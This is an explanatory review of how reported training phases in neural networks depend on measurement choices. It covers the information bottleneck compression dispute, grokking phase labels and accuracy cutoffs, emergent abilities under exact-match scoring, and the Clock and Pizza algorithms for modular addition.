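A later dispute concerned the claim that a network first fits its training data and then spends most of training discarding information about its inputs. Both sides of the balance scale debate could read the network's answers directly, but here the amount of information had to be estimated, and the estimate depended on how the analyst rounded the network's activity.

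### Information about the input and the label

Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, that knowing one thing tells you about another. If X is the input and T is the activity of one layer,

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the input beforehand and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains once the layer's activity is known. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, it takes 12 yes-or-no questions to pick one out, so H(X) is 12 bits. If every input produces different activity, the layer carries all 12 bits. If the layer only sorts the inputs into two equally large groups, it carries one bit. I(T;Y), the layer's information about the correct label Y, works in the same way.

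Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked both quantities in small networks that sorted 4,096 inputs into two classes. The networks had up to seven layers, 12 to 2 units wide, and used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained each network from 50 random starting points.

For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the labels. Over the following thousands of epochs, they lost information about the inputs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these the fitting and compression phases, and attributed compression to noise in training. Early on, different batches of examples pushed the weights in similar directions. After about epoch 350, the batches mostly pushed them in different directions, and the weights moved at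 random among settings with low error. They argued that this random movement erased irrelevant details about the inputs.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning, which is why the claim attracted so much attention. But when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the layers lost information about the labels as well as the inputs during compression.

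### Why the measurement needs bins

These networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activity. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between input and layer is infinite for tanh and many other activation functions, as Geiger (2020) explains in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*. With a finite list of inputs, the mutual information usually stays at its maximum, because different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activity. For the 4,096 inputs, the curve would be a flat line at 12 bits.

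To get a number that changes, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as identical, which the network itself does not do.

A single unit is enough to show the effect. Suppose its input x is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and it outputs tanh(wx), where the weight w grows during training. The rightmost bin starts at 14/15, so every input with wx above 1.68 falls into it. The table also shows a ReLU unit, which sets negative values to zero. Its 100 bins run from zero to 8, the largest value it reaches.

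| Weight w | tanh, 30 bins | ReLU, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.3 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | 1.81 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| True value at every weight | 3 bits | 2 bits |

The tanh unit's apparent gain and later loss of information are both effects of the binning. At the start, a small weight puts all the outputs into the two bins next to zero, and the measured information rises as a larger weight spreads them out. At w = 2, the four positive inputs give 0.964, 0.9993, 0.99999 and 0.9999998, which all fall into the last bin, and the negative inputs all fall into the first, so the binned outputs preserve only the sign of the input. The eight outputs are still all different before binning, and a later layer with large enough weights could separate them.

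The ReLU unit loses information because it maps all four negative inputs to zero. But it does this at every value of the weight, so it has no compression phase.

The number of bins determines when the tanh unit seems to finish compressing. With 30 bins, all the inputs on each side have merged once w passes 1.68, but with 256 bins this doesn't happen until w reaches 2.77.

### Networks that did not compress

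Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, analyzed a similar one-unit model with normally distributed inputs. The measured information rose and then fell toward one bit for a tanh unit, but kept rising for a ReLU unit.

They then repeated the original experiment and found both phases with tanh units and 30 bins. But with ReLU units and 100 bins between the lowest and highest activity of the whole run, information about the input rose steadily in every ReLU layer. They also estimated the information by kernel density estimation, which assumes random noise in the activity instead of sorting it into bins. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, tanh networks again compressed and ReLU networks did not.

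Saxe and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of batches causes compression, by computing every update from the full training set. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. To test whether compression helps networks generalize, they looked for networks that did only one of the two. Some deep linear networks generalized well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting. These results damage the theory more than the missing compression phase in ReLU networks does, because they hold even if the 2017 measurements were sound.

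Saxe and colleagues found support for part of the original idea. When they gave a linear network 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones, its information about the useless inputs rose and then fell, but its total information about the input did not fall. The network discarded the useless inputs while it was learning the useful ones, rather than in a later phase.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the heated dispute in *Information Bottleneck*. While the critical paper by Saxe and colleagues was under review, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote on the public review site that Saxe's group did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried more estimators and still did not find the two phases. Another group then found them in the disputed network using its own estimator.

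### Bins that adapt to the network

The critics' bins also had a weakness, because activity in a ReLU network has no upper limit and its maximum can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If one range covers the whole run, all the values from a layer with low activity may fall into the lowest bin. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) therefore set the bins separately for each layer and epoch, so that each bin held the same number of distinct activity values. They also made a version of kernel density estimation in which the noise grows with the layer's largest activity.

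The experiments used networks with five hidden layers (10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units), trained on the 2017 task from 50 random starts for each type of unit. In one ReLU network, fixed bins showed little compression, while adaptive bins showed a lot. Under the same adaptive bins, some other ReLU networks compressed first and fitted afterwards, some only fitted, and some did neither. Averaged over the 50 starts, information about the input hardly changed.

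The average is a poor summary here, because a flat line can come from 50 flat runs or from runs whose rises and falls cancel out. The 2017 study also averaged over 50 starts, but its individual tanh networks followed very similar paths.

Adaptive bins do not necessarily bring the measurement closer to the true value. In the one-unit example, 30 adaptive bins would separate all eight tanh outputs at every weight in the table, and compression would vanish. Chelombiev and colleagues nevertheless found the strongest compression in tanh networks. They mention that some activities near the limits of functions like tanh are so close that the computer stores them as the same number, which is a real loss of information. They also acknowledge that they did not derive their estimators rigorously.

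### Building the rounding into the network

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided having to choose bins by building the rounding into the network. Each unit's output could take only 256 values (8 bits), and the next layer received the rounded number. If two inputs produced the same rounded activity, the network had actually lost the information that distinguished them. On the 2017 task, they could pass all 4,096 inputs through the network and count the distinct activity patterns.

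In 50 runs of 8,000 epochs, the output layer always had a fitting phase and a compression phase. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the information in earlier hidden layers stayed nearly constant. With ReLU, no hidden layer compressed. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that the 2017 result was not an artifact of binning and that the critics were also right about ReLU. The first conclusion overstates the support for the original claim, since estimates with 30 bins had shown two phases in every layer.

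They also repeated the analysis of ordinary networks with 30, 100 and 256 bins. For tanh, more bins gave higher estimates of information, but the phases still appeared in the layers that could be told apart. For ReLU, the analysis with 100 bins again showed no compression. With 30 bins, the estimate failed, and some deeper layers appeared to have more information about the label than the layers that fed them, which is impossible.

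On MNIST, they found small compression phases at around epoch 1,500 in a ReLU network that narrowed to two units. This network reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but they showed no compression because their hidden layers kept a different activity pattern for practically every image, even with 8-bit rounding.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, doubt that these measurements were reliable. Eight units with 256 values each have about 10¹⁹ possible patterns, and they calculate that a reliable estimate would need about 10³⁵ examples. The objection is fair for MNIST, whose images are a sample of all the digits people might write, but weak for the 2017 task, where the 4,096 inputs are the whole population and so there is no sampling error.

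### Binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger used units with only two possible outputs, and limited their main analysis to layers narrow enough for the available data. By their rule, 10,000 test images are enough for a layer of about ten such units. They trained 375 networks for 3,000 epochs each on four datasets, and measured compression as

(highest information − average over the last 50 epochs) / highest information.

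Most experiments scored at least 25%. A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6, for example, scores exactly 25%.

Compression in this sense is common, but a high score does not establish a compression phase. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that the score is positive whenever the peak comes before the end, even if the information is rising again in the last epochs. In the examples they plot, information about the input peaks at the first epoch, with no early rise, because random starting weights produce varied patterns of zeros and ones. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the 2017 phases were reversed. Information about the input fell first, and information about the label rose mainly afterwards.

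The link between compression and generalization was no more consistent. Nothnagel and Geiger varied the strength of weight decay and compared final information with accuracy in 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. More compressed layers went with significantly lower accuracy in 12 combinations and higher accuracy in four, while three showed no significant relationship. One reason is that compression can remove information the task needs as well as irrelevant details.

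### What depended on the estimator and what on the network

The table compares results on the 2017 task. The 2021 and 2026 entries come from networks with built-in rounding.

| Year | Units | Measurement | Compression in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | tanh | 30 fixed bins | Yes |
| 2018 | ReLU | 100 fixed bins | No |
| 2019 | ReLU | Adaptive bins | In some runs, but not on average |
| 2019 | ReLU, large weights penalized | Adaptive bins | Yes, late in training |
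| 2021 | tanh, 8-bit | Exact count | Last hidden layer only |
| 2021 | ReLU, 8-bit | Exact count | No |
| 2026 | Binary | Count of patterns | Yes |

Chelombiev and colleagues analyzed the same ReLU network with two estimators and got different results. The choice of estimator also determined how many tanh layers seemed to compress, and it accounted for at least part of the early rise. Geiger argues that most estimators respond to the geometry of a layer's activities. If the activities shrink or gather into tight clusters, more of them share a bin, and the estimate falls even though no information is lost. Two studies with different estimators can therefore report opposite results without contradicting each other. Geiger's review lists 20 sets of experiments, of which six found compression, five did not and nine had mixed results.

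Other differences remained when the estimator stayed the same, so they must come from the networks. Tanh and ReLU networks still differed in the last hidden layer with exact counting, and ReLU networks behaved differently with adaptive bins even when only their random initialization changed.

Weight decay, or a similar penalty on large weights, is the network setting most often linked to compression. Chelombiev and colleagues found that it made ReLU networks compress late in training. Schwartz-Ziv's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), cites work on MNIST in which ReLU networks compressed only with weight decay. If measured with fixed bins or fixed noise, this compression could be an artifact, because smaller weights shrink the activities. Adaptive bins rule out that explanation because they scale with the activities. But in one group of binary networks, stronger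 weight decay left the layer with more information about the input.

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) offers a possible mechanism for compression. Late in training, a network's internal representations of examples from the same class move closer together, which removes differences within the class. Stronger weight decay makes this happen sooner. The evidence is partly indirect because estimates of mutual information are unreliable in large networks, so the experiments also use a substitute measure of dependence.

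Recent work supports a narrower claim than the 2017 one. Some networks lose information about their inputs during training, with timing that depends on the type of unit, the starting weights and the regularization. A separate, late compression phase is not a general feature of training, and compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) treats ReLU networks that generalize without compressing as a reason to revise the theory. The original sequence still appears in individual cases, such as an analysis of the image network VGG16 cited in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

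### Other two-phase and three-phase accounts

Several studies divide training into phases without measuring mutual information. In *Phases of Learning Dynamics in Artificial Neural Networks*, Feng and Tu (2021) used order parameters for the size of weight updates from different batches and the agreement between them. They found a fast learning phase followed by slow exploration, but four phases when some training examples had wrong labels, so the count depended on the data as well as the metric.

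Their two phases resemble the change that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw near epoch 350, when agreement between batches began to fall. The two boundaries would probably fall close together in the same run, because they rest on similar measurements. But neither has to coincide with compression. Saxe and colleagues found the change in batch agreement in every network they examined, including those that never compressed. In tanh networks, this change and compression had merely happened at about the same time.

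Schneider and Prabhushankar (2024), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, measured how well the input can be reconstructed from a layer's activity. The reconstruction error was nearly constant at first, then fell, and finally rose. A layer can become harder to decode without losing information, so the final rise may not be compression. In the one-unit example at w = 2, the outputs for inputs 3 and 4 differ by about 0.00001. A decoder of limited precision would confuse them, although the mutual information is still 3 bits.

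*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which researchers trained two identical copies of an image classifier on the same batches in the same order, changed the weights of one copy by a tiny amount at a chosen step, and later compared the copies. An early change could lead to networks that disagreed on many test images and were separated by a region of high loss. A later change had much less effect. The boundary between early and late was near step 2,500 for VGG-16 and between about steps 100 and 500 for ResNet-20.

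A second measurement supports this boundary. The researchers tracked the neural tangent kernel, which describes how learning from one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel changed rapidly at first and then stayed within a narrow range of directions. This shift came at about the same step as the change in sensitivity, but the network kept learning afterward. When the researchers replaced the rest of training with a simplified version that freezes the kernel, test accuracy was generally lower the earlier they switched.

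As percentages of the training run, the 2017 and 2025 boundaries can look similar, but these percentages, like the plot widths of the invented accuracy curve, depend on how long the researchers chose to train. The 2017 boundary is at epoch 350 of 10,000, or 3.5% of the run. If the 2025 study used batches of 128 images, a common choice, its boundary for VGG-16 at step 2,500 is about epoch 6 of 160, or 4% of the run. With the same batch size, its boundary for ResNet-20 would fall within the first epoch and a half, less than 1% of the run.

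## Sudden learning, thresholds and the choice of metric

In the compression dispute, sorting a unit's outputs into bins made smooth changes look like phases. Accuracy can have a similar effect because it counts every answer as either right or wrong. This matters most when a network seems to acquire an ability suddenly.

The best-known case is grokking, in which accuracy on unseen examples rises long after accuracy on the training examples. OpenAI researchers first reported it in 2022, in a two-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The network trains on some pairs of numbers and is tested on the rest. Two runs in 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of checkpoints, show how long the delay can be. In addition modulo 53, training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 93, but test accuracy did not pass 90% until epoch 1,637. In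 addition modulo 113, with a smaller share of the pairs in the training set, accuracy passed the same thresholds at epochs 136 and 10,017. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) cites work that confirmed grokking in the pre-training and fine-tuning of large transformers as well.

### Four labels for whole runs

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) sorts training runs into four phases. A run's validation accuracy is the model's accuracy on examples held out from training.

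| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Confusion | No | No | Not applicable |

These are phases in the physicist's sense, regions on a map whose axes are training settings such as the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and weight decay. Each run gets one label. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) also uses "confusion", "memorization" and "comprehension" for successive periods within one run, so "memorization" can mean either a run that never generalizes or the early part of a run that later does.

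Most of the maps describe a toy network that adds two numbers from 0 to 9. It looks up a learned code for each number, adds the codes and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer. On maps of the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, the grokking region lies between those for comprehension and memorization. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that grokking comes from badly tuned settings.

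The toy task has 55 different pairs, 45 for training and 10 for validation, so a network must get all ten validation pairs right to exceed the 90% cutoff. If the rule were "at least 90%", nine would be enough. A network that quickly learned nine of the ten and needed another 5,000 steps for the last would then count as comprehension rather than grokking.

Whether a run exceeds the 1,000-step delay also depends on how fast the whole network learns. Suppose a run reaches the training cutoff at step 200 and the validation cutoff at step 700. The delay is 500 steps, so the run is classed as comprehension. With all learning rates cut to a tenth, the network might follow nearly the same path at a tenth of the speed and reach the cutoffs at about steps 2,000 and 7,000. The delay would then be about 5,000 steps, and the run would be classed as grokking. A cutoff on the ratio of the two times, 3.5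 in both cases, would give both runs the same label. Liu and colleagues varied only the decoder's learning rate on most maps, so the effect there is less simple, but speed alone could still account for part of the border between comprehension and grokking.

### Moving the cutoffs

The two 575-lab runs show how labels change near a border. The table is based on the assumption that each epoch is one step, which is true when every update uses the whole training set.

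| Rule | Addition modulo 53 | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Original cutoffs | Grokking | Grokking |
| Grokking needs a delay of at least 2,000 steps | Comprehension | Grokking |
| Limit of 10,000 steps instead of 100,000 | Grokking | Memorization |

The second run misses the shorter limit by 17 steps.

The step limit has already caused a disagreement about real results. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on MNIST and mapped its four phases. Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023) repeated the work in *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"* and argued that the original memorization phase was grokking with a longer delay, but they found another memorization region when they tried a wider range of settings. A memorization label means only that the network had not generalized by the step limit, so the label is more reliable when the limit is longer.

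Later researchers have used "grokking" without requiring a delay. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained small networks on modular addition and division under 384 combinations of settings. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) studied a transformer with only 11,856 weights.

| Study | Training cutoff | Cutoff on unseen examples | Limit | Minimum delay |
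|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 90% | 90% | 100,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Kataria | 99% | 95% | 150,000 steps | None |
| Ootani | None | 70% | Usually 1,200–1,500 epochs | None |

In Kataria's runs, the delay ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. A run with a 100-step delay has "grokked" by this definition, but Liu and colleagues would probably call it comprehension. The share of runs that grok therefore can't be compared between the studies.

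Kataria reports that 297 of 356 completed runs grokked, and describes a sharp phase boundary at a weight decay of about 1.0, below which generalization is "structurally suppressed". The counts don't support so strong a description, because many runs below the boundary also grokked, though nearly every run above it did. Kataria tried four values of weight decay with 96 runs each. Even if all 192 runs at the two higher values grokked, the other 105 successes must have come from the two lower values.

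Some of the failed runs might also have generalized with more steps. According to Kataria's fitted formula, cutting weight decay to a tenth makes generalization take about 4.4 times as long. A run that would have generalized at step 40,000 would then need about 175,000 steps, which is past the limit.

Random seeds matter most near the 150,000-step limit. When Kataria repeated ten of the configurations with five seeds, the time to generalization typically varied by 8%, but by 18% in a configuration near the border. If the times there followed a bell curve with an average of 140,000 steps, about a third of seeds would miss the limit. A map with one seed per point, like Kataria's, would then label that point partly by chance. The fitted formula depends less on such choices, and its exponents stayed stable when Kataria changed the accuracy cutoff.

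The exact position of a cutoff matters little when few results fall near it. Ootani's runs mostly ended close to chance or close to perfect, so moving the 70% cutoff hardly changed the results. The border between comprehension and grokking is different because it depends on a delay, which can take any value. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), changing a single number that scales the weights moved runs from grokking to ordinary learning, yet for most seeds the final test accuracies differed by only a few percent. In that experiment, runs with different labels differed much more in how they learned than in how well they finally performed.

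### Internal changes before the rise

Nanda, Chan and colleagues examined a network's internals during grokking in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They found that the trained network adds numbers using waves of a few "key frequencies", an algorithm that the next section explains. They then used two measurements to follow that algorithm through training. Notes from Bau Lab define them as follows.

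- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing every frequency except the key ones. It shows how well the general algorithm works alone.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss after removing the key frequencies. It shows how well the network can do without the general algorithm.

Nanda and colleagues used these measurements to divide the run into three phases. In memorization, the network learns its training examples individually. In circuit formation, it builds the general algorithm while its training performance stays roughly constant. In cleanup, weight decay removes the memorized answers, and test accuracy rises. An observer with only the accuracy curves would see a long plateau and then a jump, and would have no reason to divide the plateau.

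*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applies the same division to networks that learn other mathematical operations. Excluded loss falls during memorization and rises afterward, as the network starts to rely on the general algorithm. Restricted loss begins to fall by the end of circuit formation, before test accuracy rises. The paper describes the change from memorizing to generalizing as smooth and the three phases as partially overlapping. The order of events is therefore better established than the exact training steps at which one phase changes to the next.

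Researchers can also make these measurements only in hindsight, because they must first find the key frequencies in a trained network. An early change in those frequencies doesn't reliably predict grokking, either. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, prevented grokking in addition modulo 97 by changing only how they divided the data. They always put a + b and b + a on the same side of the split between training and validation. Validation accuracy stayed low across ten seeds and splits. Some frequencies still grew stronger than others, though much less than in a network that groks, so an analyst who tracked them would have reported slight progress toward grokking even though it never happened.

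The experiment also shows that a network could meet a lower accuracy cutoff without being able to add. In an ordinary random split with half the pairs in training, about half of the unseen pairs have their mirror image in the training set. A network that had memorized its examples and learned only that order doesn't matter could therefore score about 50% on the unseen pairs. When Tian and colleagues reduced the share of mirror pairs on the same side of the split from 100% toward 70%, grokking gradually returned.

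Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, use the task's symmetries to divide training into three stages. These are memorization, symmetry acquisition and geometric organization, in which the network's internal codes for the numbers settle into a simple shape. Test accuracy rises in the second stage, whereas Nanda and colleagues place the rise in their third. Both accounts could describe the same run, since Nanda and colleagues track the removal of memorized answers, while Hwang and Park track agreement between related answers.

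Hwang and Park tracked the second stage by measuring how much a network's predictions differ between inputs that should have the same answer. They did 20 runs per task, and the runs in which this difference fell below a certain level reached perfect test accuracy. This relationship is partly guaranteed, because a network that answers everything correctly must also give such inputs the same answer.

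The experiment without weight decay is more informative. A small network still reached perfect test accuracy on modular addition, so weight decay is not always necessary for generalization. But the network trained on 80% of the pairs, far more than in most grokking experiments, so the result doesn't show that networks trained on less data could generalize without cleanup.

### All-or-nothing scoring

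*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In a plot of performance against model size, each point is a separate model, so a sudden jump between two points is not an event in any model's training.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous ones produce smooth and predictable changes. Exact match, a common nonlinear metric, gives credit only if every token in an answer is right.

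Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of tokens right | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while an improvement half as large, from 0.80 to 0.95, adds 49. The first model in the table would most likely score zero on a test with 100 questions, and a reader could conclude that it has no ability at all.

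Real errors are not independent. If a model either solves a problem completely or gets every token wrong, exact match equals accuracy per token and the effect disappears. Also, because p¹⁰ is a smooth function of p, it can make a gradual improvement look steep but cannot create a discontinuity. If p jumped from one model to the next, both scores would jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues objected to calling an ability unpredictable when a different score would have made it predictable. They did not say that researchers should stop using exact match, which suits tasks such as giving a phone number, where an answer with one wrong digit is of little use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats their argument with the example of token-level measures that improve smoothly with scale while exact match jumps.

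### Jumps that remain in continuous scores

Du and colleagues tested this argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice questions. They replaced accuracy with the probability the model assigns to the correct choice, and with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices. Schaeffer and colleagues had also used the Brier score. Like accuracy, both measures improved markedly only after the model's pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level.

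These jumps therefore remain when the metric changes, but they appear when performance is plotted against loss, not against model size or training time. Du and colleagues used intermediate checkpoints, so a lower loss on their plot can come from a larger model or from longer training. They also proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher pre-training loss and present at lower loss. That definition is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't distinguish differences between models from changes in one model during training. If the loss falls slowly, a sharp bend on their plot can correspond to a gradual change over time.

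*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. One kind of jump remains when researchers train the same model with many seeds and the results fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. Suppose 10% of seeds succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the largest. The average score then rises steadily with size, although each network either has the ability or lacks it. A researcher who trains one network per size will instead see a jump, at a size that depends partly on luck.

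Berti and colleagues argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence as physicists and biologists use the term. They would look for a simple internal mechanism that explains the ability, and they note that researchers have not yet applied this standard to most of the 137 abilities on the usual list.

### Suddenness within one run

Test accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, so the sudden rise in grokking could in principle be an effect of the scoring. Ootani's results rule this out, at least in that small transformer. In addition modulo 10, the loss on unseen examples stayed near 2.30, the value for guessing evenly among ten digits, and then fell sharply. Because the loss is continuous, it would have fallen gradually if the network's predictions had been improving all along. Together with the internal measurements of Nanda and colleagues, this suggests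 that a network's outputs can change suddenly by any reasonable metric while the mechanism behind them develops gradually.

By contrast, these runs showed almost no delay. Training accuracy was never far ahead of accuracy on unseen examples during the rise. Nanda and colleagues had already distinguished abrupt change from grokking, noting that networks change abruptly even with plenty of data, whereas grokking also needs limited data and regularization.

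Averaging over seeds can hide a real jump. Across Ootani's ten seeds, the change occurred between about epoch 320 and epoch 760, so the average curve would take about 440 epochs to rise even if every change were instantaneous. POLCA revealed a similar effect among groups of examples within a single run.

Single runs can also mislead. When Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions and therefore the rounding, 49 of 300 seeds switched between grokking and not grokking, with no detectable change in the overall rate. Ootani had earlier drawn three conclusions from single runs, including that a graphics processor suppresses grokking, and all three failed when repeated with more seeds. The suddenness is robust in these experiments, but rounding can determine whether a run near the border between grokking and not grokking shows it.

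The evidence from a small language model is weaker. Hong and Hong used five seeds and a Shakespeare model with 3.6 million weights. The average length of correctly formed words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters in an S-shaped curve, while the loss stayed smooth. At about the same time, the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed. Hong and Hong present their statistics as continuous measures that answer Schaeffer and colleagues' objection.

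However, the statistics start from an all-or-nothing decision. A word counts as correct only if it appears in the training text, so one wrong letter can make it incorrect. By default, the model also always wrote the most likely next character. If the right character's probability rises from 49% to 51%, the output can change completely while the loss hardly moves. The scoring argument predicts this combination of a smooth loss and a sudden change in the words. Several of the statistics changed together, but they are not independent confirmations because they all depend on the same sorting of words. Measuring the probability of whole words at each checkpoint would be a better test.

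A sudden change within a run can also produce a jump between model sizes that changing the metric would not remove. In Kataria's formula, doubling a network's width shortens the time to generalization by a factor of about 1.2, so if the narrower network generalizes at step 33,000, the wider one does so at about step 27,400. Someone who stops both at step 30,000 will find the ability only in the wider network. A continuous score could show the same gap, because the narrower network may still be close to chance. Training both for another 5,000 steps would close the gap.

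## Two named algorithms for modular addition

Networks may learn other algorithms for modular addition besides the one Nanda and colleagues tracked through grokking. Other researchers reported a second in very similar networks and named the two Clock and Pizza. Both names refer to configurations, like the polygons in the small autoencoder, rather than to phases of training. Since 2025, a third group has argued that the two are the same algorithm.

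### Numbers on a circle

Both algorithms perform addition modulo p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p is 12 and 9 + 5 = 2. A network starts with no information about the order of the numbers. It represents each number as a list of weights called an embedding.

In many trained networks, the embeddings place the numbers on circles. The number n sits at an angle of 360° × kn/p, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, the numbers follow their usual order. With k = 5 on the 12-hour clock, the neighbors of 0 are 5 and 7. A network typically uses several frequencies, each with its own circle.

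### The two procedures

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes both algorithms as starting from a circle and ending with a score, or logit, for every possible answer c. The network outputs the answer with the highest score. Let A, B and C be the angles of a, b and c on the circle.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles.

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Calculate cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
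3. Give each answer the score cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C matches the summed angle.

For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, the angles are 270° and 150°. Step 2 gives the point (0.5, 0.866), which is at 60°, the position of 2.

The Pizza algorithm works inside the circle.

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Average the two points. For 9 and 5, these are (0, −1) and (−0.866, 0.5), and their average is (−0.433, −0.25).
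3. Find which line through the center the average lies on. All pairs with the same answer have averages on the same line, and the lines for different answers divide the disc like slices of pizza.
4. Give each answer the score |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C).

The average may lie on either side of the center, so step 3 uses absolute values to get the same result for opposite directions. If the average lies in direction t, then |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, which has the same value at t and t + 180°.

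The table compares three sums whose answer is 2.

| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 | Pizza score for 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Pizza fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the center, which lies on every line. With p = 59, the modulus in the experiments, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but numbers 29 apart are nearly opposite. At frequency 1, their scores shrink to 3% of full size. At frequency 2, the same numbers are almost side by side and their scores stay near full size, so a second circle can compensate for the first.

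The algorithms also need different operations. Clock multiplies values from the two inputs, which attention can do. Pizza needs only addition and absolute values, and two ReLU units can produce an absolute value.

### Two metrics for telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues first compared two one-layer transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gave both inputs the same weight. They then defined two metrics based on the differences they saw.

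**Gradient symmetricity** measures how similarly small changes to the two inputs' embeddings affect a score. For a triple (a, b, c), it is the cosine similarity between the gradient of c's score with respect to a's embedding and the gradient with respect to b's. Zhong and colleagues averaged it over 100 random triples. Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and the metric is 1. For an exact Clock with one circle, the formulas above give a similarity of cos(A − B). This is 1 for inputs 7 and 7, −0.5 for 9 and 5, and −1 for 10 and 4, and it averages zero over all pairs.

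**Distance irrelevance** measures whether the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs. It is

average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference / standard deviation among all pairs.

An exact Pizza network's scores for correct answers depend only on the difference between the inputs, so the metric, a ratio of two standard deviations, is 0. An exact Clock network gives every correct answer the same score, so both standard deviations are 0 and the metric is undefined. A trained Clock network therefore gets a high value because of variation that the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues were surprised that their Clock network's scores varied with the sum of the inputs, and suspected that the last step was imperfect.

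*The Clock and the Pizza* calls the constant-attention network a Pizza and the ordinary one a Clock. The Pizza network scored 99.37% for gradient symmetricity and 0.17 for distance irrelevance, while the Clock network scored 33.36% and 0.85. An exact Clock would have a gradient symmetricity of zero, well below 33.36%, so the network chosen to represent the algorithm departs from its formula.

Evidence beyond the metrics also supports the Pizza label. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the Pizza network's circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas overlap, so even the wrong one can fit well. In tests on artificial scores, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) found that each formula explained 81% of the variance in scores produced by the other. The gap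 between 75% and 99% is therefore more informative than either number alone.

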